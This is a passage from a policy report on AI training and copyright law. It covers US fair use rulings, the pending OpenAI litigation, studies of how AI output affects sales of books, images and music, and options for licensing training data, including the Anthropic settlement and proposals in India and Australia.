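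The line between generative and non-generative AI is not entirely clear, though. A commentary on Sag's website, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), found it murky when Bibas drew it in the trial court. The appeals court's method could also apply to any model, because it looked beyond the training to the finished product. Madigan (2026) states his view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested soon in other AI cases.

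Much will depend on how broadly a judge describes the purpose of the use. A company might train on recorded songs and sell a song generator. If the judge describes its purpose as learning the patterns of music, the use looks highly transformative. If the judge describes its purpose as supplying people with songs to listen to, the company has the same purpose as the record label and looks a lot like ROSS. The second description is harder to apply to a general chatbot.

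The remark about ease could also hurt developers. Alsup accepted that training Claude reasonably required whole books. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Copyright Office noted that developers have trained some systems entirely on licensed or public-domain works. A copyright owner could argue that unlicensed novels, like Westlaw's headnotes, only make development easier. The developer would answer that those systems are not as good, and a court would need evidence of how much worse they are.

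### The cases still waiting

The Congressional Research Service describes fair use rulings in only the three cases above, out of more than 150 lawsuits. The most important undecided case is the OpenAI litigation, which combines about a dozen suits. Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November and had not ruled by 11 November.

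Stein could rule for either side, or find the facts too disputed and send the case to a jury. The publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work, damages would come to $8.1 billion if every work qualified separately. Many probably wouldn't, because courts can treat a collection of articles as one work.

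None of the three AI rulings binds Stein. He must follow the appeals court for New York, whose older decisions help both sides. In 2015, that court held that Google's book scanning was fair use. In 1994, it held that photocopying of journal articles by Texaco's scientists was not fair use, partly because publishers had set up a way to license the copies. The Texaco decision lets judges count lost fees in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". This is the owners' best answer to the circularity argument that persuaded Alsup and Chhabria. The Copyright Alliance says a robust market for training licences already exists. Sag replies that a deal made to get access to data, or to avoid a lawsuit, doesn't prove that a wider market exists.

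Stein also has to apply the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph. The Court found that when Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, that use served much the same purpose as the photograph. The Copyright Alliance says the decision seriously weakens the earlier cases that developers rely on.

The Congressional Research Service lists no fair use ruling on music or pictures in its November summary, and describes the studios' suit against Midjourney as pending. A ruling on either would be very important because songs and illustrations are creative works, and AI-generated versions may compete with them more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel.

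ROSS, which closed its platform in 2021, has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. It also plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

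### What a ruling could settle, and when

The Supreme Court could settle whether dilution counts as market harm, whether lost training fees do, and whether a court should judge a pirated download separately from the training that follows. Its answers would bind every federal court, but judges would still have to apply them to the particular model and works in each case.

Only Congress could give the novelist a way to see training records before she sues, or require payment for a use that courts consider fair. Congress could also write a rule that applies only to future training, whereas a court that finds training unlawful makes the developer liable for past copying that is still within the time limit for suing.

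The Supreme Court probably won't decide whether AI training is fair use for years. The Warhol decision came about 26 months after the appeals court first ruled, and *Google v. Oracle* took about three years from the same stage. At that pace, a decision in the ROSS case would arrive between late 2028 and late 2029. But the Court turns down most requests to hear cases, and it might prefer to wait because parts of the ROSS case remain unfinished in the trial court. If the Court did take the case, it could rule without saying much about chatbots.

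The OpenAI litigation would resolve more questions, but later. Suppose Judge Stein rules in March 2027. If the appeal took as long as the one in the ROSS case, about 19 months from the trial judge's ruling, and the Supreme Court then took as long as it did in the Warhol case, the Court would decide around December 2030. That is almost two years after the end of the Congress that opens in January 2027.

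## Does AI training harm the market for human work?

Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta partly because the authors suing it had almost no evidence that AI was hurting their sales. Researchers have since produced a good deal of evidence, most of which suggests that AI has made competition tougher for human creators. Much less of it shows that this competition depends on training AI on those creators' particular works, and that training is what a law requiring permission would control.

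### Three ways to lose money

An author might lose money if a model gives readers her book, or enough of it that they don't buy a copy. The risk depends on how much of the book the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce passages covering about 32% of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, while Pythia 12B would reproduce 0.18%. But hardly anyone reads a novel by prompting a chatbot for its text, and in the OpenAI litigation, text from the plaintiffs' books seldom appeared in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The risk is probably greater for poems and song lyrics, which are short enough to reproduce whole.

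She might also lose sales to AI works that copy nothing from her, such as a romance that somebody generates in an afternoon and sells for a dollar. The market dilution theory is based on this harm, and most of the studies measure it.

Finally, she might lose a licence fee. Alsup and Chhabria would not count this as harm, because she has lost a fee only if the developer owed it, and that depends on whether the training was fair use. Congress can avoid this circularity by deciding that developers should owe a fee, but it needs a reason other than the lost fee itself.

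### What to compare with

Chhabria listed what future plaintiffs would have to show. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) summarises his questions. The last and hardest is how the threat to the authors' books would differ if developers were not allowed to copy them.

A hypothetical novelist would sell 10,000 books a year without generative AI but now sells 8,000. If every developer had trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright works, she might sell 8,500. AI has therefore reduced her sales by 2,000, but only 500 of those lost sales are due to training without permission. If models trained on permitted works wrote equally good thrillers, none of the loss would be due to training without permission, and requiring permission would not restore any of her sales.

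Nobody can observe the 8,500 directly. Most studies compare sales before and after AI arrived, or in markets with more and less AI, so they estimate something closer to the 2,000.

### Which writing readers prefer

The 2025 experiment tested whether AI could imitate well-known authors. Chakrabarty and his co-authors recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, and paid them $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works as ebooks and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works.

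The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 choices between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a number above 1 means a preference for AI.

| Question | Readers | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI | How often they chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
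| Which is better written? | General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Trained writers | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. General readers chose the fine-tuned AI excerpt 70% of the time, so the odds were 70 to 30 for the AI excerpt and 30 to 70 for the human one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4.

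Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. These figures exclude the work of turning the model's raw text into a coherent novel, which could be considerable.

This experiment is the best evidence that training on particular books matters. Trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts until the researchers fine-tuned the AI on the author's own work. But the AI was competing with graduate students imitating authors such as Margaret Atwood, not with the authors themselves, and readers who like a 450-word excerpt may not want a 300-page book written the same way. General readers thought the AI wrote better than the humans even before fine-tuning, so an author could face competition from a model that was not fine-tuned on her books.

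The researchers concluded that fine-tuning a model on one author's collected works to imitate her should not be fair use. They thought general-purpose models had a stronger claim to fair use.

### Book sales

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines actual sales. The researchers ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 ebooks released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all of them self-published genre fiction. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures.

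Books in which the detector flagged more than 25% of the text made up 20% of the titles but earned 11.3% of the revenue around their launch. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

In the study's sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over about three years while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Average revenue would probably have fallen even without AI, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and new books usually sell best. Every book was new in the first quarter, but by 2026 many were two or three years old.

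A fairer measure is average earnings from advance orders and the first 90 days on sale, counting only books that sold. These earnings were lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, they fell in seven, so the decline was not simply due to weak AI books lowering the average. The exception was the group covering fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where earnings for books with no detected AI text rose 35%.

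That pattern is consistent with dilution but doesn't prove it. The researchers call their comparisons associational because genres differ in many other ways. Launch revenue rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, which doesn't fit a steady decline.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found less damage to established authors. They sampled more than 330,000 Amazon ebooks of all kinds and ran previews of 48,193 through an AI-text detector. Monthly releases had risen from about 100,000 to over 300,000, and by 2025 most new books contained detected AI text. These books averaged about 6 reader ratings, compared with about 82 for the others. Authors who were publishing before this increase released more books than before. A later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these authors' output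 of books without AI stayed stable.

The two studies can both be right, because Reimers and Waldfogel measured releases and ratings, not income. An author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each.

Neither study sorts the AI books by what their models were trained on. The closest evidence is a test of rare phrases, meaning runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books and 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books without AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap can't show copying from any particular book. The fairly high figure for the books without AI suggests that genre fiction reuses a lot of phrases even when people write it.

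### Pictures

In December 2022, a large stock image site began accepting AI images for some subjects but not others, such as those involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the two groups. Where the site allowed AI images, total sales rose 39%, but sales of non-AI images fell substantially and the number of artists supplying them dropped by about 23%. The site charges the same price for every image, so customers weren't choosing AI images because they were cheaper.

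This is stronger evidence than the book figures because the excluded subjects show roughly what would have happened without AI images. But it measures the effect of allowing AI images, not of how developers trained the generators. Goldberg and Lam think their results may support some compensation for the owners of training images but do not justify a ban, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

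Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, also uploaded less work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied what happened after the US company Anlatan launched its NovelAI image generator in October 2022. They used comic artists for comparison, because early generators could not reliably keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Relative to the comic artists, illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1%. Those who linked to a commercial page, such as one selling subscriptions, cut theirs by 14.3%. Viewers also bookmarked fewer of their pictures.

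The cuts were larger among illustrators whose favorite subjects, such as Pokémon, appeared in more AI pictures. This suggests that illustrators were responding to competition and not only to pessimism about AI. It also complicates the case for requiring permission, because an illustrator who draws Pokémon doesn't own the characters. Even if a law required developers to get permission from the characters' owner, the illustrator might still lose her audience.

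Training itself can lead creators to produce less. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2024 study by Peukert and colleagues, which found that stock image creators produced less after learning that their work was being used to train AI. Requiring permission might reassure such creators, even if it didn't reduce competition from AI.

It is harder to tell how much income artists have lost:

- In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, the economist Christos Makridis compared US artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to language models. He found little evidence of lower earnings through 2023, and mixed evidence on employment.
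- Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals, who reported fewer job opportunities and more stress.
- About 12% of Japanese creative workers in a survey by the Freelance League of Japan said AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*.
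- A Nikkei survey of about 300 Japanese visual creators in spring 2026 put the figure at 22%, Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reported.

Makridis's earnings figures end before today's image generators arrived, and exposure to language models is an odd way to measure AI's effect on painters. The surveys are more recent, but respondents can't easily tell whether they lost a commission to AI or to a client's smaller budget.

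### Music

In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means software was playing the tracks to collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

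Uploads of AI-generated tracks to Deezer grew from 10,000 a day to 75,000 in just over a year, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). So far, though, they have mostly produced clutter and fraud. Deezer said in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months.

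Deezer's figures may understate the threat on other streaming services, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The Star noted that AI bands were getting millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners they were AI. But stream counts don't show whether the generator had to be trained on any particular musician's recordings. A fraudster needs only a track that passes for music, and a generator trained on licensed songs could presumably make one.

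### Freelance writing and news

*Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found in 2023 that ads for writing and image-making jobs on online freelance platforms fell significantly after ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney arrived. Much paid writing is work like product descriptions and company newsletters. A model can probably learn to write those without training on novels, so a rule requiring permission for training might not bring many of the jobs back.

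News publishers can lose readers to AI in two ways. A search engine can fetch and summarise this morning's article even if its model never trained on the newspaper, so a rule that covered only training would not stop that. A chatbot can also answer questions from what it learned in training, and requiring permission to train could make more difference there. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out of crawling. The models trained without those pages memorised less *New York Times* text and lacked some specific knowledge from the excluded publications. People who wanted that information might have to go to the newspaper or to another site that had repeated it.

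### Creators who gain, and work the data miss

Some creators are earning money from AI. In the Amazon study, 385 authors released further books with substantial AI text after their first, and 287 of them published more books a month than before. Eight titles under one author's name brought in $1.7 million in a year, and the top single book made $643,000, both before Amazon took its share. Zhou and Lee's 2024 paper, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, found that image generators made artists more productive and that other artists might rate their AI-assisted work more favorably, according to Boston University (2025). But the average picture became less original in its subject matter.

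The gains don't necessarily go to the people who bear the losses. Fewer than 0.5% of established Pixiv creators took up AI. Readers also gain a little. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in May 2026 that AI books raised the value readers got from new books, beyond what they paid, by about 7% in 2025.

All these figures come from places where sales or uploads are easy to count. Traditionally published books make up about 0.3% of the Amazon study's sample, so it offers little evidence about the sales of literary novelists or historians. Deezer's figures cover streams, not commissions for film scores or advertising jingles. None of the studies measures lost work for screenwriters or translators, so they can't support strong claims about those jobs either way.

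### Would models trained on permitted works do the same damage?

An ideal test would be to train two models, identical except that only one was trained on the disputed works, then release both and compare their effects on sales. Researchers have tried training such pairs of models on a small scale.

*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) describes an image generator trained on about 9 million photographs, after nearly all paintings and drawings were filtered out. The researchers then gave it between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In 76.2% of comparisons, people thought it matched an artist's style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator trained on a great deal of art, when Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. People chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time over a different technique that used Stable Diffusion. So training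 on art in general helped, but a model could learn to imitate an artist without much of it.

The evidence on text is mixed. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), adding newspapers to a Norwegian model's training data raised its average score by 6.37%, while adding fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, which might matter more to someone generating novels. *Stacked from One* (2026) reported that models given further training without Books3 predicted text less well than those that had it. Books seem useful as a group, even if removing any one of them would hardly affect a model. None of these experiments tested whether readers would buy what the models wrote.

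The case for requiring permission is strongest when somebody trains a model on one person's work to imitate her. The copying and the competition are then closely connected, and the copying made a large difference in the reader experiment. But the requirement would be hard to enforce against individuals if a couple of dozen paintings are enough to train such a model.

For general-purpose models, the evidence that AI competes with human work is much stronger than the evidence that training without permission causes that competition. Copyright owners can fairly answer that free copying helped developers build these models sooner, and that a permission rule in 2020 might have given creators several more years to adapt. A law passed in 2027 can't recover those years, but it could slow future models by making them more expensive to build. A legislator who wants that should defend the law as a way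 of slowing AI.

A permission rule could also bring authors some income if developers chose to pay for books, even if it didn't restore their sales. But a developer has little reason to offer much for a novel if leaving it out would make very little difference to the developer.

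## Could AI developers license the works they train on?

If Congress required permission, developers would have to find the owners and agree terms with them. How hard that would be depends on whether the owner is, for example, a self-published author with six thrillers and no agent or a large publisher with 14,000 titles and a rights department. Developers could sign deals directly with owners or buy a collective licence from a body that represents many of them. Congress could instead create a compulsory licence, or let developers use any work whose owner had not opted out. All four arrangements already exist somewhere, so their faults are fairly well known.

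### Direct deals and what they cost

Publishers are the easiest to license from, because a developer can negotiate one contract for thousands of books and receive clean files. But a publisher can only sell rights its authors have granted, and few older contracts mention AI. When HarperCollins arranged a deal for some of its older non-fiction in 2024, reportedly with Microsoft, it asked each author to agree. The price was $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher.

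The self-published author may never get an offer, because a few hours of a lawyer's time could cost more than her six books are worth to a developer. The tech trade group CCIA told the U.S. Copyright Office that developers were unlikely to bother with less prominent creators and would deal mainly with the largest copyright owners, who are also the most likely to sue. Start-ups such as Created by Humans try to help by offering developers many authors' books together.

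Many large copyright owners have signed deals with AI developers. IT Brief Australia lists deals between OpenAI and both the *Guardian* and News Corp, between Google and the Australian news agency AAP, and between the music generator Udio and Merlin, which represents independent labels. The three major record companies have also made arrangements with AI platforms.

Most licensing prices are secret. Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year under a 2025 agreement that includes training, and News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Both deals also cover the right to show readers current journalism, so the price of training alone can't be determined from them. The film studio Lionsgate let the video company Runway train a model on its library in 2024 for an undisclosed sum, while Disney's deal with OpenAI ruled out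 training.

### The Anthropic settlement

The price people quote most often for a book is about $3,000, from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the Bartz case, which a judge approved on 20 July 2026. It covers 482,460 works, and owners claimed payment for 440,490 of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), on a blog that warns authors about bad deals, quotes a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan. She subtracted about $122 million for lawyers, expenses and administration, then divided the rest by the number of claimed works:

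($1,500,000,000 − $122,461,308) / 440,490 = about $3,127 per work

If their contract is still in force, the author and publisher usually each get half. An author who has recovered her rights, or never had a publisher, keeps everything. Our self-published author would get about $18,760 for six eligible books, while a novelist with a publisher would get about $9,380 for six. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and Writer Beware estimated the publisher's share at $21 million.

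Many authors resent the split with publishers. The settlement also leaves out books whose copyright nobody registered in time. One author complained that her publisher had cost her about $4,500 by failing to register three of her books, and would still take half the money for the two it did register.

Nobody knows when class members will be paid. By early September, two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees, and a class member had filed a notice of appeal over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Anthropic is also paying in instalments until September 2027.

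The settlement resolved a dispute over pirated copies, so the amount is not a price for training, which Judge Alsup had already ruled was fair use. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that authors gave up only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their books up to 25 August 2025. Anthropic got no right to use the books in future and must destroy the pirated files.

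AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying a settlement after using pirated copies to train Claude. But Anthropic has told the court that it did not train any commercially released model on files from the two shadow libraries in the settlement.

Anthropic was also paying to settle a lawsuit. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, damages on the listed books would have come to about $72 billion. A developer seeking a licence faces no such threat and can leave a book out, so it might pay much less than $3,000 per book. But it might also pay more, because a licence would cover future use.

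### What a whole training set would cost

Suppose a developer's training set has 10 trillion tokens and includes a million books still in copyright, of about 120,000 tokens each. The table shows what the books would cost at four different prices, and what the whole set would cost at the same rate per token.

| Price per book | Basis | One million books | All 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
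| $10 | Assumed price of a second-hand copy | $10 million | $833 million |
| $750 | Usual minimum for statutory damages | $750 million | $62.5 billion |
| $3,127 | Anthropic settlement, after costs | $3.1 billion | $261 billion |
| $5,000 | HarperCollins deal, for three years | $5 billion | $417 billion |

The largest developers could afford the books at any of these prices, even the HarperCollins rate, which comes to about $1.7 billion a year. A start-up couldn't pay that. The last column helps explain why the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office that licensing would cost "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". That estimate is plausible only if developers have to pay something like book prices for the entire web, and nobody would pay that much for text such as hotel reviews.

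A share of revenue would be easier for small companies because they would owe little until they earned something. But it might pay authors very little. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue paid out 2%, the total would be $200 million. If that were divided by length across the whole training set, each book would earn $2.40, so the self-published author would get $14.40 and the publisher about $34,000. If it were divided among the million books alone, each would earn $200, so she would get $1,200 and the publisher $2.8 million. Which works share the money could therefore matter more to her than the percentage.

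Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, warned the Copyright Office of a "worst of both worlds" in which fees shut out all but the largest developers and still earn creators almost nothing. The Copyright Alliance replied that small royalties can add up, and that a low price is no reason to pay nothing. Both points are fair, but the author would have to receive the $2.40 many times for it to add up to a substantial sum.

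### Collective licensing

A bar that plays recorded music buys a licence from a performance society such as ASCAP or BMI instead of negotiating with each songwriter. The licence covers the society's whole catalogue, and the society divides the money among its members. A similar body for books would suit the self-published author well, since she could join once and let it deal with every developer. The publisher could use it for small customers and keep negotiating directly with the big ones.

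Dividing the money would be harder than in music, where a society can count or sample how often radio stations play a song, because nobody can count how often a chatbot draws on a particular book. A society could pay for each title a developer used, which would reward people who publish a lot of short books, or pay by length, which would reward padding. Either way, it would need the developer's records. Even music societies have had trouble with data. Music Reports, which handles music licensing, told the Copyright Office that the societies are so poorly equipped for digital services that they typically outsource the administration.

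Antitrust law is another problem. ASCAP and BMI have operated for decades under settlements supervised by the Justice Department. Courts have allowed their blanket licences partly because a customer can still get a licence directly from the songwriter.

The White House's suggested antitrust exemption, which Giella reported, would address this worry. Copyright owners disagree about how much the antitrust risk matters. The Authors Guild said it was the obstacle to collective licensing, while the Copyright Alliance pointed out that many societies already operate without an exemption. The Copyright Office asked the Justice Department for guidance, including on whether an exemption would help.

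An antitrust exemption would make it safer for authors to negotiate together, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to negotiate. If the courts find training lawful, a collecting society would have little leverage over a developer that could buy a thriller for $10 and scan it.

A society's other weakness is that it can license only its members' works. Some European countries deal with this through extended collective licensing. Once a society represents enough owners of a certain kind of work, the government lets it license all works of that kind, including non-members' works, except those whose owners opt out. The developer's license then covers even the works of a self-published author who has never heard of the society, though the society has to find her before it can pay her.

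Spain proposed a decree of this kind for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it by February 2025. The Authors Guild has proposed a more limited scheme. It would cover past training on everyone's works, with a right to opt out and sue. For future training, it would cover only works that people don't usually earn money from, and professional authors would license through their own organisations.

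### A compulsory licence, and India's proposal

Congress created the first compulsory licence for songs in 1909 because it feared that one company would monopolise player-piano rolls. Under what is now called the mechanical licence, anyone who pays a set fee can record a new version of a song that has already been released on a record, even if the songwriter objects.

The main complaint about the licence is that it has lasted more than a century. The fee stayed at two cents a copy until 1978. By the 1960s, record companies large and small depended on the licence so heavily that some copyright owners who opposed it thought they might be better off improving it than abolishing it. In 2018, Congress added a blanket version for streaming services because negotiating song by song cost too much. The services then paid the new collecting body about $424 million in past royalties that they had never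 matched to an owner.

The self-published author might welcome a licence that paid her without a negotiation, if the collecting body could find her. The publisher could no longer refuse a developer or sell one an exclusive deal. Most copyright owners and technology companies that discussed the idea with the Copyright Office disliked it. The Office agreed that it had serious disadvantages, because setting rates can take years of expensive hearings and the result is hard to undo.

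India is considering a mandatory licence that would let developers train on every work they can lawfully access. A government working paper proposed it on 8 December 2025 (LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Copyright owners could not opt out. Developers would pay a fixed percentage of their worldwide gross revenue, but only once they had put a system on the market (IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing*, 2025). A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review, and a single non-profit body would collect the money (BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*). The plan also includes royalties for past use (BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*).

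India's proposal would spare developers from tracking down millions of copyright owners, and a start-up would pay nothing while it was still building its model. But charging a share of worldwide revenue looks like a mistake. If 20 countries copied India and each took 2%, a developer would owe 40% of its revenue.

*Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, objects that a committee can't know the right price without a market, and that creators would have only one body to deal with. It also doubts that the money would reach creators, citing a labour welfare fund that collected ₹5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) without paying it out.

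The plan has stalled. The committee behind it had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still hadn't prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while ANI's lawsuit continues. The judge took the provisional view that OpenAI's training was lawful under India's existing copyright exceptions, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. He also wrote that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if training needed licences from multiple sources. That is a reasonable objection to thousands of separate deals, but a poor one to the government's plan for a single licence. If his view of the law holds, though, developers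 have little reason to accept any licence.

### Opting out, and the Australian dispute

The European Union's opt-out is part of a wider exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. An owner who objects must have "expressly reserved" the right, and for online material should do so in a form that software can read. The usual method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should leave alone. Owners can't opt out of mining by universities and other research organisations for scientific research.

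The publisher has staff who can add the right code to its websites and ebooks. The self-published author can do the same on her own site, but she doesn't control the bookshop's site, the blog that quoted her first chapter or the pirate library that has all six books. Other people's software may also strip her notice out of a file. And if a developer has already trained a model on her books, an opt-out will only keep them out of later models.

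The U.S. Copyright Office thinks an opt-out conflicts with the basic principle that a copier needs consent. If Congress wanted one anyway, the Office advised that it should be simple enough for an author with no technical knowledge to use, should not require her to contact every company separately, and should not depend only on robots.txt. A central register might meet those conditions, but matching every scraped page to it would be difficult, particularly for a small developer.

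Australia shows how badly owners can take the idea. In October 2025 the government ruled out a data-mining exception and said it would look at paid collective licensing instead, according to the Attorney-General's Department. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train on Australian works without the artist's control. Two months later, Senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation papers in parliament. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options:

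- A developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected.
- A developer would sign deals with collecting societies, which could also license works by people who were not members.

Under both options, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. The first could be especially bad for self-published authors, because the developer would pay large publishers, and those deals would entitle it to use self-published books without paying their authors. The second, a form of extended collective licensing, might at least earn these authors something.

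Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan a data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". In October, the News Media Alliance (2026) and other groups protested to Albanese about the proposals, including a reported version in which developers would contribute to a funding pool. OpenAI's head of global policy had reportedly told an Australian newspaper that the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia until the copyright barriers were settled.

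The government had still not released a draft law by 2 November, when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) warned that the proposals would destroy the market for voluntary licences. The record industry then published a poll of 1,524 adults in which 78% wanted to keep the present rule on permission and 9% wanted to change it (Laguilles (2026), in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*). The industry had an interest in that result, but the margin is wide. Later that month, The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) covered "Not theirs to take", a petition campaign launched by the music society APRA.

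### Training only on permitted works

A developer could avoid most of these negotiations by using works that are out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. It can already do this for some products. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on pictures it had permission to use, such as those in its own stock library. According to the Copyright Office, Fairly Trained, which certifies models built without unlicensed copyrighted works, has certified more music models than any other kind.

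General language models are harder to train on only licensed or public-domain text. The best-known attempt is the Common Pile, which researchers released in June 2025. It contains about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including old books, research papers, government documents and computer code. The researchers used it to train two 7-billion-weight models called Comma, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

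The larger run scored about 50% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, compared with about 46% for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. Comma did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense, perhaps because government documents and research papers contain little about daily life.

Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so Comma's results are more than three years behind today's leading models. By 2025, the best models scored around 90% on MMLU. Much of the gap comes from size and computing power, since leading models are far larger and train on several times as much text. Nobody has published a matched comparison at that scale.

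Another collection, KL3M, has more than two trillion tokens of mostly legal, financial and general text. Its makers recommend it as a base for small or specialised models, to which a developer could add other licensed data. Meta told the Copyright Office there was no evidence that licensed or public-domain data was enough to build a competitive leading model. The Common Pile shows that such data can produce a useful small model, which doesn't refute Meta's claim. Neither of our two copyright owners would earn anything from a small model like that.

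### How far licensing could go

Scholars disagree about whether licensing can work for AI. The Congressional Research Service cites one who thinks markets could develop through collecting societies, compulsory licences or companies that bundle content as streaming services do, and another who doubts that collecting societies are practical for training data. Sag objects that no society can represent billions of owners. This objection is hard to answer for the web as a whole, because most of those owners have never thought of a product review or a forum post as something to license, and many are anonymous.

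Finding and paying owners is more practical for books than for web pages, and the Anthropic settlement is good evidence of that. Its administrators gathered addresses from writers' groups and more than 170 publishers, and wrote to nearly 595,000 people and companies. According to the Authors Guild, they reached owners of 99.5% of the listed works. The court set aside $18.2 million for administration, or about $38 per listed work. These were registered books, so their owners were easier to trace than most. Still, $38 is a tolerable overhead on a payment of $3,000. At the same rate, administration for 10 billion web pages would cost $380 billion, not including any payments to owners.

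The U.S. Copyright Office advised Congress to let the licensing market develop for now, and to consider extended collective licensing for particular kinds of work if the market fails. This advice is sensible for books, music and stock photographs, where developers are already signing deals, but less helpful for the open web, where there may never be much of a market.

Waiting also won't show how many licences developers would buy if they had to. The Office itself noted that uncertainty about fair use may be distorting the market, since some companies buy licences to avoid legal risk while others rely on fair use and buy none.

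If Congress decides to require permission, it would do better to start with books, recordings, films and stock pictures, because developers can usually find their owners. It could leave ordinary web pages under an opt-out or an extended licence. Developers would then have to pay the self-published author for her thrillers, but she would need to protect the short stories on her website herself. None of the bills that would require permission makes this distinction.

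## What it would take for a bill to pass in 2027

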